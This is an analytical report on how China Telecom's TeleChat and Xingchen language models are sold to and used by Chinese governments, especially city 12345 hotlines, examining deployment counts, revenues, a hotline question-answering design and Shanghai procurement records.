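# China Telecom's TeleChat and Xingchen models in Chinese government services

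## What China Telecom sells to governments and how many deployments it claims

China Telecom is one of China's three big state-owned telephone and internet carriers. It had 439 million mobile subscribers and 201 million broadband subscribers at the end of 2025, according to its *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. Since 2023 it has built large language models, the type of AI system behind chatbots, and it sells versions of them to Chinese governments. Xingchen (星辰, "stars") is its brand name for all its AI models, which handle text, speech, images and video, and TeleChat is the name of the language models among them. TeleAI, the company's AI research institute, develops Xingchen models. Tianyi Cloud, its cloud business, rents out computing power and hosts models from other developers, so a government that buys AI from China Telecom may not be getting TeleChat.

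China Telecom claims tens of thousands of AI customers, but it is much harder to establish how many of them are governments and how many of those governments use a system daily.

### The earlier government business

Governments were buying services from China Telecom before it had a language model to sell. In June 2023, a month before TeleChat appeared, the public service centre of Changzhou, in Jiangsu province, hired the company's local branch to maintain the platform behind its 12345 hotline. Residents call the hotline with questions and complaints for local government. The agreement, 常州市便民服务中心's *政府采购合同* (2023), is an ordinary service contract whose title lists the maintenance fees under a project to make the hotline more effective.

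In a contract from the same summer, the Changzhou police (常州市公安局, 2023) made the branch their only partner for a telephone service that helps people get badly parked cars moved out of their way. Callers dial 114, long known as the directory enquiries number, and China Telecom provides the call-takers and the premises. The police wanted to keep such calls off 110, the police emergency number. The arrangement could run for three years, with a new contract signed each year only if the police were satisfied with the last one.

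Cloud and network contracts can be far larger than the AI projects later built on them. Xuhui, a district of Shanghai, agreed to pay the company's Shanghai branch RMB47.08 million to maintain its government cloud and network, under 上海市徐汇区政府采购中心's *2025年徐汇区政务云、政务网综合运维服务政府采购项目的合同*. The customer is the district's centre for "grid management", the Chinese practice of dividing a city into small cells and assigning staff to monitor each. A carrier that already runs a district's servers and lines knows its officials, data and security rules before discussions about language models begin.

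### How a 12345 hotline handles a complaint

Much of what China Telecom sells to city governments concerns the 12345 hotline. Suppose a resident calls it to report that a drain outside her building has been overflowing for a week.

The call-taker first checks whether the matter can be settled by phone. Many can, because the caller only wants to know which papers to bring to an office or when it opens, and the call-taker can read the answer from a database. If the problem needs a visit, such as an overflowing drain, the call-taker writes a work order recording the address, the problem, its category and the resident's contact details.

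The next step, often the hardest, is dispatch, which means choosing the department that must deal with the work order. The water authority may be responsible for a drain under a public road, while the property manager may be responsible for one inside the housing compound, under the subdistrict office's supervision. A department that receives the wrong work order can send it back, and the resident waits while the hotline tries again. Once the right department has cleared the drain, it reports the result and someone replies to the resident. Hotlines commonly call back later to ask whether the problem is fixed, and cities use the answers to rate their departments.

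Departments that receive complaints from the 12345 hotline also have their own software. In *上海城建服务热线系统（2026年升级改造）采购需求*, a Shanghai research institute for construction and transport (上海市城乡建设和交通发展研究院) invited offers of up to RMB1 million to upgrade the system behind the city's construction hotline by the end of 2026. The institute wants a new subsystem to supervise how well staff handle work orders, and better tools for finding patterns in the data. It says it needs the upgrade because the 12345 hotline requires departments to act on complaints promptly and handle them well. It also wants to deal with problems before anyone complains.

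Nearly every step in this chain consists of reading or writing short texts under time pressure, so the hotline is an obvious place to try a language model. The model could draft the work order, suggest the department or find the answer while the caller is still on the line.

### The models

China Telecom launched TeleChat in July 2023. It then released versions with 7 billion and 12 billion parameters that anyone could download and run, and in 2024 announced one with a trillion. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and models with more of them are usually more capable and cost more to run. A 52-billion-parameter version became the basis of a question-answering system for a city hotline.

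The newest generation drops the TeleChat name. On 17 September 2026 the company's AI subsidiary released Xing4.0-29B-A4B, a "mixture of experts" model with 29 billion parameters, of which 4 billion are active at any moment. A model of this kind is divided into many parts and uses only a few of them for each piece of text, which saves computing. According to 东方财富网's *中国电信旗下企业发布新一代星辰大模型* (2026), Xing4.0 is small enough to run on a consumer graphics card after compression. That could matter more than a high benchmark score to a county office that is not allowed to send its files to an outside server.

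Xing4.1-Preview followed on 4 December 2026 and is about ten times larger, with 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. China Telecom trained it on 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend AI processors with Huawei's MindSpore software, according to 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026). It can take in about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, enough for a long case file with all its attachments. The company puts its training efficiency at 93% of what Nvidia's chips and software achieve. *中国电信2026数智科技生态大会圆满举办* (张 and 许, 2026) repeats that figure without describing the test. Domestic hardware is itself a selling point for a state company with state customers, and China Telecom's slogan for its approach translates roughly as "national chips train national models".

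*中国电信Xing4.1-Preview* (谭 2026) lists knowledge bases for government and business, official documents, meeting minutes and reports in fixed formats among the intended uses of Xing4.1-Preview, along with computer code and long tasks that the model carries out by itself. In November 2026 the Chinese benchmark SuperCLUE ranked the model joint third for agent tasks and third for coding, according to figures that China Telecom supplied. Xing4.1-Preview and Xing4.0 are both open to download, but they came out too late to have been used in the deployments that the company counted for 2025, which must have used older Xingchen models or another developer's.

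### From a general model to an industry model

A general model is trained on a large amount of public text, but it lacks local details such as which office in a particular city issues food-stall permits, or whether that job recently moved to a different bureau. An industry model is a general model that a developer has adapted to one sector with that sector's documents and data.

The work starts with documents. For a hotline, these would be policy texts, approved answers, old work orders and a list of each department's duties, and someone has to remove duplicates and outdated rules. The developer can then train the model further on this material (fine-tuning), which changes its parameters so that it learns, for instance, the city's own complaint categories. Alternatively, the developer can leave the parameters unchanged and use a search program to find passages relevant to each question, which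 the model then uses to write its answer. This second method suits rules that change often, because staff can replace a document without retraining the model. Many systems combine both methods.

The model then usually needs to be connected to other software. China Telecom uses the word "agent" for a program that uses a model to carry out a task, such as filling in a work order or looking up the progress of an application.

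China Telecom sends people to do much of this work on site. In a speech on 4 December 2026, the chairman, Ke Ruiwen, said that many customers want AI but do not know how to bring it into their own work (辛, 2026, *中国电信柯瑞文：智云筑基 智惠新程*). The company therefore places engineers with the customer to advise, then build up the body of text, and then develop the agents. In July, Ke had listed government first among the sectors for this service, ahead of transport and manufacturing (紫牛新闻, 2026, *中国电信柯瑞文：星辰共生 智惠伙伴*).

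The company also prepares industry data that it can reuse for multiple customers. It had more than 500 terabytes by the end of 2025, covering over 14 industries. An "Urban Governance" dataset had won an official commendation by mid-2025.

China Telecom now markets all this to cities as one package, the "intelligent cloud city". It combines a platform that finds computing power (Xirang), a platform that offers models by the token (TokenHub) and a local portal where government departments and businesses choose what they need. The Shanghai version opened in May 2026 with a shop-like front page under the name AI Store.

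### The claimed totals

China Telecom's results announcements are the best source for its totals, because secondary reports mostly repeat them. The table sets out three successive announcements.

| Date | Industry models | Industry agents | Industry customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | over 80 | more than 30 | over 20,000 |
| End of 2025 | over 110 | over 350 | over 37,000 |
| Mid-2026 | no new total | more than 420 | no new total |

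The first row comes from China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2025*. The figures for the end of 2025 are in the annual results, and the Chinese annual report, 中国电信 (2026), repeats them. The directors accept legal liability for that report's accuracy, so the numbers carry more weight than marketing claims. But the auditor's opinion covers the financial statements, which don't include the counts of models and customers.

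The chairman's statement in China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* updates the number of agents in the last row but not the other two figures. It adds counts of 102 industry "Skills" (packaged instructions that an agent can load for a particular task) and 142 large models on TokenHub. TokenHub is a marketplace, and the 142 covers the models offered there, whoever made them, so it is not an update of the 110.

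Between June and December 2025 the number of agents rose more than tenfold, while the number of industry models rose by a little over a third. The company's engineers may have become much more productive, but it seems at least as likely that new tools made agents quick to produce, or that the company began to count smaller things as agents. The announcements don't define "agent", so readers can't tell which explanation is right. Totals for Skills also vary greatly depending on what is counted. There were 102 industry Skills in August 2026, but 东方财富网 reported in September that TeleAgent, China Telecom's general-purpose office agent, had more than 50,000 Skills, and in December Ke put that number at 180,000.

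Even with perfect definitions, none of these totals would show how many deployments are working. For example, China Telecom could adapt one model for hotlines and build three agents on it, one to draft work orders, one to suggest a department and one to answer questions in text. Ten cities might sign contracts, and a year later six might use the agents every day, two might still be testing them, and two might have returned to their previous process. The company could truthfully report one industry model, three agents and ten customers, although only six cities had a deployment in use. China Telecom publishes counts of models, agents and customers, but not how many customers use what they bought, how often, or for what.

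The customer total also depends on the product. 东方财富网's *中国电信柯瑞文：智能服务收入突破80亿元，着力打造领先的AI服务商* (2026) puts TokenHub's customers at more than 70,000, nearly twice the 37,000 of a year earlier. TokenHub mainly serves small and medium-sized businesses, which pay for models by usage. A shop that buys a few million tokens there and a city that commissions a hotline system each count as one customer.

No published total covers government alone. The 37,000 customers span 15 industries, including "government affairs". The closest figure is in China Telecom's 2025 annual results, which reported Xingchen platforms for government services and city management in over 250 prefecture-level cities. That is roughly three-quarters of China's administrative units at that level, which number a little over 330. The company's education platform was in more than 160 cities and its healthcare platform in more than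 120.

The platforms reach many cities, but the count of 250 is a loose measure of AI use. It includes any city that uses one of the platforms for market regulation, social governance or city operations, and China Telecom does not report how many of those cities use a language model in this work. For the intelligent cloud city, which is explicitly an AI product, the August 2026 figure is 30 cities, and the announcement describes those platforms as under development. A reasonable guess is that China Telecom has put large models into government work in somewhere between 30 and 250 cities.

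### The money

In 2025 China Telecom reported "intelligent revenues" of RMB12.3 billion, about 2.3% of its operating revenues of RMB529.6 billion. (Total revenue under Chinese accounting rules was RMB523.9 billion, which gives the same share.) A footnote defines intelligent revenues as income from AI and "intelligent computing services" for customers. They therefore come from private firms as well as public bodies, and include the rent a company pays to train its own model on China Telecom's chips. The government share is unknown, and only part of that share paid for TeleChat or other Xingchen models.

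China Telecom's intelligent revenues were RMB6.3 billion in the first half of 2025, which leaves RMB6.0 billion for the second. Revenue did not grow in the second half even though the number of customers rose by 85% and the number of agents more than tenfold. Many of the new customers must have been paying very little, or had not begun to pay, unless a fall in income from computing offset what they paid.

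Later figures cannot settle this, because the company changed its categories. For the first half of 2026 it reported RMB31.1 billion from an "Intelligence Business", which includes computing power, platforms and data as well as models and applications. By the company's own comparison, that revenue grew by only 7.1%. In December Ke reported more than RMB8 billion of "intelligent services" revenue up to October, an increase of over 70%. If that covers the first ten months of 2026, revenue for the same months of 2025 was about RMB4.7 billion. But China Telecom had reported RMB6.3 billion of intelligent revenues for the first six months of 2025 alone, so "intelligent services" and "intelligent revenues" cannot be the same category.

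### Dongguan: a China Telecom deployment that runs DeepSeek

In February 2025 Dongguan, a manufacturing city in Guangdong province, put DeepSeek-R1 on its government cloud. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had released this large language model as an open model the month before. China Telecom's local branch and Tianyi Cloud deployed it with the city's own digital company, under the guidance of the municipal bureau for government services and data. The announcement by 天翼云 (2025) does not mention TeleChat or Xingchen.

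China Telecom contributed everything around the model. Tianyi Cloud installed the full 671-billion-parameter version on Huawei Ascend hardware and managed the computing through Xirang. It set the model up privately for the city so that government data would stay on the government's own systems. Tianyi Cloud says its engineers made the model four times as fast as the original and cut the cost of deployment by 75%, but the announcement includes no details of how they measured either.

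The announcement also shows that a city can install a model before all the planned services are running. Officials could use the model for meeting minutes, programming and data analysis, but it was not yet linked to the 12345 hotline in February 2025. The city's installation of Yuezhengyi, the office app of Guangdong's civil servants, would connect to DeepSeek at a later stage, and AI would then support the hotline, a customer-service robot and a training assistant. A reader who saw only the headline about faster government services might well have mistakenly counted Dongguan as a hotline deployment.

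Dongguan is not unusual among China Telecom's customers. The company told investors in mid-2025 that it was bringing in other developers' models to give customers a choice, and Shanghai's 12345 hotline uses Xingchen and DeepSeek together. This makes commercial sense for a carrier, which earns money from the cloud, the network and the engineers whichever model the customer prefers. Being one of China Telecom's AI customers is therefore not evidence that a city uses TeleChat. Dongguan may well be one of the 37,000, but the company has not published a list of them.

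## A city hotline's question-answering system built on TeleChat

China Telecom used TeleChat for a government hotline in another city, which it does not name, whereas in Dongguan it installed another developer's model. The company described the hotline project in December 2024 in *Operator Best Practices*, a collection of carriers' AI projects from the GSMA, the mobile operators' association. The system, built for the city's Government Services and Data Management Bureau, answers questions on subjects such as the housing fund, social security and medical insurance. China Telecom explains the design in some detail but gives no results.

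### The plan

China Telecom had already worked on the city's 12345 hotline and on the first phase of a platform for residents' requests. The new project covered more software for handling requests, related AI functions, and management of the team that runs the service.

The bureau's plan divided the hotline's work into 8 types of role, 17 processes and 44 "business nodes", or individual steps. From these it drew up 25 possible uses for a large model. It intended to pilot eight of them in two phases, with an open competition to select the best candidates. The question-answering system is the only part of the plan that China Telecom clearly describes as being in live service.

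Other uses in the plan include filling in work orders from what a caller says, suggesting a department, flagging some complaints as risky or collective, and drafting the bureau's regular reports on what residents are asking for. The hotline already had smaller AI models for some of this work, but each task needed its own. These models handled vague or multi-part questions poorly and often missed part of an address or ID number.

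### From policy documents to a trained model

The project team collects policy texts from government websites and service halls, along with material from books and encyclopedias. The files are PDFs, Word documents and slides. A model analyses each page's layout, picks out the policy content and discards web addresses and advertising. The system then removes duplicate chapters and paragraphs, partly with a technique called MinHash.

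MinHash estimates how much two texts overlap without comparing them word by word. A program breaks the texts into sets of short overlapping character sequences, A and B. Their overlap is J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. A hash function turns every sequence into a number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each text. The probability that the two smallest numbers match equals J. If they match for 180 of 200 different hash functions, the estimated overlap is 90%.

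This works well for copies of the same notice on five websites, but revised policies are harder. A new version often differs from the old one by a single date or amount, so the program could treat them as duplicates and keep the wrong one. China Telecom does not explain how the system chooses between versions.

The model then drafts question-and-answer pairs from the cleaned documents, and quality inspectors review them. China Telecom says this produced thousands of pairs. Elsewhere in the same case study, it lists tens of thousands of manually organised pairs, a figure that may cover the whole collection.

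China Telecom also uses the documents to train TeleChat 52B, which has 52 billion parameters. It first continues the model's general training on the original policy texts, until the model can reproduce the relevant passage when asked to explain a point. It then fine-tunes the model on residents' questions paired with answers from those texts, and annotators correct the answers over several rounds. This training is meant to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that language models write as fluently as true ones.

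### One question, two routes

The housing fund is a compulsory savings scheme that employees and employers pay into, and members can use the money to buy or rent a home. The question, rules and numbers in the following example are invented. A resident writes, "My landlord's put the rent up. How much can I get out of my fund each month?"

Policy documents use more official language, so the system rewrites the question to match, perhaps as "monthly limit on housing-fund withdrawals for rent". It then looks for a similar question among the stored pairs. (China Telecom does not give the exact order of these steps, but this is the most likely one.) One stored question, "How much can a tenant withdraw from the housing fund each month?", scores 0.94 for similarity, above the cut-off of 0.85, so the system returns the answer that an inspector approved, which is up to RMB1,500. Using a stored answer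 is cheaper, and the large model cannot make anything up because it does not write the answer.

If the inspectors have not yet approved a pair about rent and no stored question scores above 0.6, the system answers the same question from the policy documents, which it has divided into passages by subject. It runs several searches in parallel, and a re-ranking model sorts the results by how well each passage fits the question. China Telecom adapted this model to read longer passages, which makes it easier to keep a rule together with its exceptions. TeleChat then uses the best passages to write an answer, telling the resident that she can withdraw up to RMB1,500 a month if she does not own a home in the city.

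Both routes can give outdated answers when a policy changes. If the city raises the limit to RMB2,000 on 1 July, the stored answer remains RMB1,500 until someone edits it. The similarity score would still be 0.94, because it measures whether two questions are alike, not whether the answer is still correct. On the other route, the search may find both the old and new notices, and TeleChat may use the old one or repeat the old figure from its training data.

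A wrong match causes a different error. For example, the collection might have no pair about rent but have one for "How much can I withdraw from the housing fund each month to repay my mortgage?" The wording is close enough to score 0.88, so the system tells the resident that she can withdraw the full monthly payment. An inspector approved that answer, and it is correct for people with mortgages. A cut-off of 0.95 would have prevented the mistake, but it would also have sent the good match at 0.94 to the large model. China Telecom has not published its cut-off or the share of questions that take each route.

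A system can also avoid a wrong match by asking the resident what she means. Tianyi Cloud (天翼云) sells a government assistant that similarly combines stored answers with document search, and it can ask for clarification when a request is unclear. Here, asking "Is this for rent or a mortgage?" would have been enough to find the right match.

### Callers who speak dialect

Phone calls add another step, because software must turn the caller's speech into text before it can look anything up. China Telecom estimates that about a fifth of the population does not understand Mandarin (Zhang, 2024, *China Telecom Brings Out Nation's First LLM*). In May 2024, the company launched a Xingchen speech recognition model for more than 30 dialects, including Cantonese, Shanghainese and Wenzhounese. Unlike TeleChat, which answers questions, this model transcribes speech. A mistake at this stage, such as transcribing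 "rent" as "mortgage", would affect every later step.

China Telecom tested the model in Fujian, Jiangxi and Guangxi and said it could handle about two million calls a day. The tests were in the company's own customer service, according to The Star's *Telecoms player TeleAI surmounts dialect challenge* (2024), so the figure does not refer to government hotlines. Some local governments were also using the model by then, but Zhang does not name them.

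The *People's Daily* article *“人工智能+”，央企咋布局？* (李, 2025) reports that Xingchen speech recognition was in use on 12345 hotlines by April 2025. It says callers could freely mix the 30 dialects the system recognised, whereas earlier models typically recognised only one. The article gives no error rates and names no cities.

In Shenzhen, Guangdong, China Telecom's tools transcribe hotline calls in real time and find material for the call-taker, according to 潘's *用数字温度守护民生* (July 2026). Hotlines in 20 of the province's 21 prefecture-level cities use some of the company's AI tools, mainly to sort, merge and tag requests. Guangzhou's hotline has a voice menu in Mandarin and Cantonese, according to 粤TV's *湾区政务AI赋能12345* (2026), which does not name the supplier. 潘 lists Guangzhou among the hotlines that China Telecom has helped to upgrade, so the dialect model may well be behind that menu. There is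 little evidence that the model handles less common dialects on a government hotline.

In GSMA's *Operator Best Practices* (2025), China Telecom describes Wendao, a TeleChat-based service through which older people book taxis by phone. Wendao had by then served nearly 1.5 million people, with pilots in Rizhao, Dezhou and Shangzhi. The company claims support for more than 40 dialects but says it must keep adding recordings, because dialects in China change over very short distances. A model that "supports" a dialect may still misunderstand many of the people who speak it, and the count of 40 doesn't measure how often that happens.

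### Does the hotline system work?

China Telecom claims that the system handles complex questions much better and makes the service friendlier. It also says that using small models for simple questions keeps costs from rising significantly. It published no figures for accuracy, time saved, residents' satisfaction or the number of questions answered in the unnamed city, and readers have no way to check its claims.

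It is also unclear whether the system's answers go to residents, human call-takers or both. China Telecom calls the system a customer service robot that responds to residents, but also says that the bureau has deployed it "to assist agents in resolving citizens' requests". "Agents" here means the call-takers, although the same case also uses the word for the system's software modules. Who sees the answers matters in the housing-fund example, because an experienced call-taker might notice that RMB1,500 is last year's limit, but a resident almost certainly would not.

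Call-takers could check answers more easily if each answer cited its source. China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview traces citations better than earlier models, according to DoNews's *星辰大模型Xing4.1-Preview正式发布* (2026). It is unknown whether the city has replaced TeleChat 52B with a newer model.

Governments do ask suppliers for the missing figures. 深圳市政府's undated list of wanted AI projects, *“城市+AI”应用场景清单（第四批）*, includes a question-answering assistant with more than 90% accuracy and more than 90% user approval. Shenzhen's public assistant, 深小i, now has a reported first-answer accuracy of over 95%, according to 樊 (2026), in *从“人找服务”到“服务懂人”*. It has more than 680,000 question-and-answer pairs and passes difficult cases to human staff. The article names no supplier, so these results can't be credited to China Telecom.

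The unnamed city may be Shenzhen, which has a bureau of the same name. Its hotline system is called 民意速办, roughly "public requests handled quickly", which resembles the "quick response service for citizen requests" in the GSMA case. But other Guangdong cities have similar bureaus, and Huizhou's hotline has a similar name. China Telecom told 潘 that AI dispatch in Shenzhen was more than 95% accurate and that staff accepted over 85% of its suggested categories. Even if the city is Shenzhen, these figures don't supply the missing results, because a system can route complaints well and still give residents outdated answers.

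China Telecom's chairman said in a December 2026 speech, as reported by 辛, that AI handles 80% of calls to the company's own 10000 customer service line in Guangdong without a human. He did not say how many of those callers had their problem solved.

### China Unicom's figures

GSMA's 2024 collection also includes a hotline project by China Unicom, a rival state-owned carrier, and gives figures for this one. China Unicom's model helps call-takers on the Liaoning 12345 hotline find answers and fill in work orders. The company says the average call fell from 186 seconds to 133, a reduction of 28%. Work orders were 90% accurate and over 30% more complete than before, and the accuracy of the material offered to call-takers rose by 60% over older methods.

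These figures are of some use, but they are also incomplete. China Unicom does not say which dates it compared, how many calls there were, or whether anything else changed at the hotline in the meantime. A call can also be shorter because the caller gave up. Later in the same case, the company shows a cut of only 15% for 12345 hotlines, about half the Liaoning figure, perhaps because the 15% covers several hotlines. GSMA's *China Unicom* (2025), a shorter summary of the project, repeats the figures for work orders and answers but omits call length.

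China Unicom also disclosed more about prices than China Telecom, which gave none for its TeleChat project. China Unicom had completed six projects on this platform since 2023, worth nearly RMB11 million in total, and was working on three more worth nearly RMB29 million. The average value per project rose from under RMB2 million to almost RMB10 million.

GSMA's 2025 collection includes a separate system from China Unicom, an assistant for social-security questions that does much the same job as China Telecom's. It combines DeepSeek with document search. China Unicom says fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the assistant's policy explanations from 61% to 88%, which still leaves about one in eight wrong. TeleChat's error rate in the unnamed city could be higher or lower, but the comparison gives some idea of how much checking such a system may need.

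## Shanghai's 12345 hotline

Shanghai publishes much of its purchasing paperwork, so readers can check China Telecom's claims about the Shanghai hotline more closely than its claims about the unnamed city. These records confirm that the use of large models has spread quickly at the hotline, but not that China Telecom supplies them or that a large model produced the best-known results.

### The company's account

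In August 2025 the magazine Xinmin Weekly (新民周刊) ran a business feature on Shanghai Telecom, China Telecom's branch in the city. According to the feature, the branch built its own government model by combining Xingchen with DeepSeek. The model serves the 12345 hotline, the urban operations hotlines of Pudong, Hongkou, Changning and Jing'an districts, and 12333, the line for employment and social security. The feature is promotional in tone and claims that the model lets the city address problems before they appear.

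According to the feature, the hotline handled more than 10 million calls in 2024, and about 4.394 million work orders had to go to a department. "Smart dispatch" sent 4.068 million of them, or 92.58%, with an accuracy above 90%. People presumably dispatched the remaining 326,000 or so.

At an accuracy just above 90%, up to about 407,000 orders a year, or 1,100 a day, could be misdirected. At 95%, there would be half as many. 新民周刊 does not explain what "accuracy" means here. It could be the share of suggestions that match a human dispatcher's choice, in which case the dispatcher may correct the rest before they leave the hotline, and residents may never notice those errors. It could also be the share of orders that departments keep instead of sending back. In that case, every counted error takes up somebody's time, and the count excludes wrong orders that a department dealt with anyway.

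There is no comparable figure for human dispatchers, but a tired person choosing among hundreds of offices could easily be wrong more than one time in ten.

### From 4 seats to 400

According to the 2026 purchasing requirements for data analysis and large models at the hotline, it began exploring large models in 2023 to draft work orders, help answer questions, and produce material for reports. The drafting tool turns what a resident says on the phone into the text of a work order. It ran at 4 seats in 2024 and 80 from 2025, and the city sought large-model services for 400 seats in 2026.

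The first two figures describe use, but the third describes a purchase, so the city wanted 400 seats but may not have had that many running. Still, it probably wouldn't have asked for five times as many seats if it had been unhappy with the tool at 80.

The city also asked to rent 104 accelerator cards, the specialised processors that large models run on, with 88 for inference (running the models for users) and 16 for training. The price form for the previous year's tender lists 40 "card-years". If the two figures measure the same thing, computing power grew 2.6-fold while the number of seats grew fivefold.

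Large models are only part of the purchase. Of the 319 lines in the price list, 70 are for large-model uses and their security audit and computing power. Almost as many (69) are for the hotline's display screens, which have separate views for topics such as typhoons, school admissions and shopping festivals. Most of the remaining lines are for data work and regular reports to city leaders.

### Six uses for a large model

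The 400 seats come with six applications:

- Online shopping complaints. An automated phone menu recognises that a call is about an online purchase, then transfers the caller or drafts the work order.
- An assistant for call-takers. It follows the conversation, brings up relevant entries from the knowledge base, picks out the details that a work order needs and checks for duplicates.
- Self-service. Residents who write in through online channels can file a request without a call-taker. Software classifies it, chooses a department and fills in the forms.
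- Messages. The model interprets written and voice messages, answers policy questions and guides residents through a form.
- Returned orders. When a department sends an order back, the model helps judge who was at fault.
- Measurement. A screen collects data on how well the other five are working.

Only the assistant closely resembles the tool that ran at 4 seats and then 80. With self-service and messages, a resident may deal with software alone, without a call-taker to catch its mistakes. The message system would also automatically close messages that it classifies as invalid or abusive. This could spare staff from reading many unpleasant messages, but it would also close a genuine complaint if the model misclassified an angry message as abusive.

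The tool for returned orders matters to officials as well as residents. A department may return an order because the hotline sent it to the wrong office, or because the department doesn't want to do the work. The city hopes a model will make rulings on returns faster and fairer. But the model would learn from past returns, so if staff tended to side with powerful departments, its rulings could well favor them too.

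### Did a large model dispatch the orders in 2024?

The drafting tool could only have been used for a small share of the 2024 orders. Even if operators had staffed the four seats day and night and each taken a call every five minutes, they would have handled about 420,000 calls in the year, roughly 4% of the total. The real share was probably far smaller.

The number of seats with a drafting tool doesn't show how many orders a large model dispatches, because drafting and dispatch are separate steps. A call-taker can type an order by hand and a large model on a server can still choose the department. Most of the other evidence suggests that dispatch uses an older kind of software.

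The three jobs the hotline assigned to large models from 2023 did not include dispatch. The 2026 requirements also list the "existing smart dispatch model" under data analysis, separately from the six large-model applications. The city wants its supplier to improve that model's data sources, accuracy and "feature engineering", in which people decide which details of a case a program should weigh, such as the district, the type of complaint or certain keywords. Feature engineering is typical of conventional machine learning, in which a program learns from past orders which department handled which kind of problem, whereas large language models mostly work from the text itself.

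The price form in 上海市政府采购中心's tender, *上海12345市民服务热线数据分析及大模型技术支撑服务项目* (2025), fits this reading. It includes 500,000 records for training the dispatch model, another 500,000 for sorting requests into the hotline's four levels of categories, and 200,000 for addresses. A conventional classifier needs large collections of this kind, although a developer could also use them to fine-tune a large model.

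However, large models may have been used in dispatch by 2026. The 2026 price list counts the update of the dispatch model in units of "large-model processing". In a separate 2026 document on speech transcription, the hotline (上海12345市民服务热线) describes its systems as combining several large models for filling in forms, transcription and dispatch. Both documents are weak evidence of what dispatch used in 2024.

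The dates also make it harder to credit the combination of Xingchen and DeepSeek with dispatching the orders. DeepSeek released R1, the model that Dongguan installed, in January 2025. If Shanghai Telecom's government model uses R1 or a successor, it can't have dispatched any orders in 2024. 新民周刊 doesn't explicitly say that it did. It attributes the 4.068 million orders to "smart dispatch", but in a passage about the large model, so most readers would assume the two are the same.

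A conventional classifier most likely dispatched nearly all of these orders, and China Telecom may have built that too. Dispatching 4 million orders automatically is an achievement whatever the software, but it is not good evidence for TeleChat or any other large model.

### Human checks, data and staff

The 2026 requirements open with ten sets of official instructions that the project should carry out. In one, Zhu Zhongming, a Party secretary who visited the hotline, told staff to respond promptly, dispatch accurately and "insist on manual review", so that every case has an outcome.

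The instruction leaves open whether staff must check every order or only a sample, and whether they must do so before the order goes out. Checking every order would be feasible. Software dispatched about 11,000 orders a day in 2024, and spending 30 seconds on each would take about 93 hours a day, or a dozen people working eight-hour shifts. A check that short would catch an obvious error, such as a noise complaint addressed to the water authority, but would probably miss the harder cases, in which an order goes to the wrong one of two plausible offices.

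Other instructions on the list encourage automation. City leaders want residents to get through at peak hours, satisfaction to reach 90%, and a large model to answer questions. The project description presents the tool for returned orders as a way to reduce the cost of human intervention.

The rented computing power must be in the government cloud, in the same network zone as the hotline's live systems, and data must not leave it. The supplier must have at least 35 people working on site, including a project manager, security staff and AI trainers. A company could not meet these terms by selling the city access to a model in its own data centre.

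Speech transcription has its own rules, since a recording can reveal more about a caller than a work order does. The transcription system may not store the original audio, keep transcripts for more than 15 days, or send anything to an outside cloud. It must run on Chinese-made servers and operating systems. Project staff need a background check and proof that they have no criminal record.

The city is less demanding about quality. 上海12345市民服务热线 requires transcription to get at least 90% of characters right in standard Mandarin and common regional accents. It lists Shanghainese among the improvements to make during the contract. For the large models, the 2026 requirements set no minimum accuracy and let bidders propose their own measures, so bidders have a reason to choose ones on which they expect to do well.

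### The contracts name no supplier

The buyer in 2025 was the city's petition office, which handles residents' complaints to the government and manages the hotline. It budgeted RMB11,293,099 for data analysis, display screens, large-model applications and computing power. Bids were due on 22 September and the service ended on 31 December, so the winner had little more than three months.

Price counted for only 10 points out of 100. The lowest bid received all 10, and every other bid received 10 multiplied by the lowest price and divided by its own. If the lowest bid were RMB9 million, a bid of RMB10.8 million would score 8.3. One extra relevant contract from the previous three years would more than make up the difference, because each earned 2 points, up to 10. Another 68 points depended on the panel's opinion of the bidder's plans and team, including 7 for the large-model plan and 5 for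 the computing plan.

These rules suit an experienced supplier, but they don't show who won. The city's procurement centre (上海市政府采购中心) was supposed to publish the winner's name within two working days of the decision, but award notices for this contract and the 2026 one are hard to find. Without them, there is no sound basis for attributing either contract to China Telecom.

China Telecom could serve the hotline without holding these contracts. The city buys the hotline's systems in separate lots, and transcription is only one of them. 上海市信访办公室's *上海12345城市运行市民感知平台2026年运维* (2026) opened another to competition in May 2026, for maintaining a platform that tracks residents' concerns. The 2025 tender also let two firms bid together. Some of the hotline's call equipment and processors run on what the transcription document calls the "telecom cloud" (电信云). This strongly suggests but doesn't prove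 that the cloud is China Telecom's, because 电信 is both the company's everyday short name and the ordinary word for telecommunications.

The evidence for the districts is similar. Pudong's urban operations centre signed a contract with China Telecom's Shanghai branch for 2026, worth RMB2,182,002. It covers "other telecom value-added services" and does not mention a model. The contract shows that the centre is a customer of the branch, as the magazine feature said, but not that it uses Xingchen.

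### A hotline bought without competition

The supplier is much clearer at 12393, Shanghai's medical-insurance hotline. In June 2026 the procurement centre invited only one company, Shanghai Telecom Best Tone (上海电信百事应), to negotiate a contract with a budget of RMB24,088,400. The company would provide the platform and the call-takers for 96 seats, 24 hours a day, until 12 July 2027.

The budget is about RMB251,000 per seat for roughly a year. Much of it must go to staff, since Best Tone hires the call-takers and has to resolve any disputes with them. Although the project is called an "intelligent consultation platform", counting the whole budget as AI revenue would greatly overstate that revenue.

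A notice about the previous year's purchase explains why other suppliers were left out, which the invitation does not. In May 2025 the city's medical-insurance centre (上海市医疗保险事业管理中心 (2025)) planned to spend RMB23.37 million on the same service from the same company. It argued that nobody could replace or rebuild the existing software and hardware quickly, that the subject was specialised, and that the service had to continue without interruption. It also said that Best Tone had done the work for years and that its experience was widely recognised. Experts reviewed the case and agreed. The 2026 budget is 3% higher.

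Best Tone has also kept a smaller contract, for the social-insurance online help desk. It was worth RMB1.53 million for the year from August 2025. For the following year, the social-insurance centre again approached only Best Tone, with a budget of RMB1.33 million for an upgrade built on the existing platform.

### How the existing supplier keeps the work

The advantage can start with an internet address. In December 2025 the Shanghai Library said it wanted to keep two China Telecom lines without a competition because a new carrier would mean new addresses (上海图书馆 (2025)). The library would then have to register every public service again with the carrier, the cybersecurity police and the national security-grading scheme. Each registration usually takes at least ten working days.

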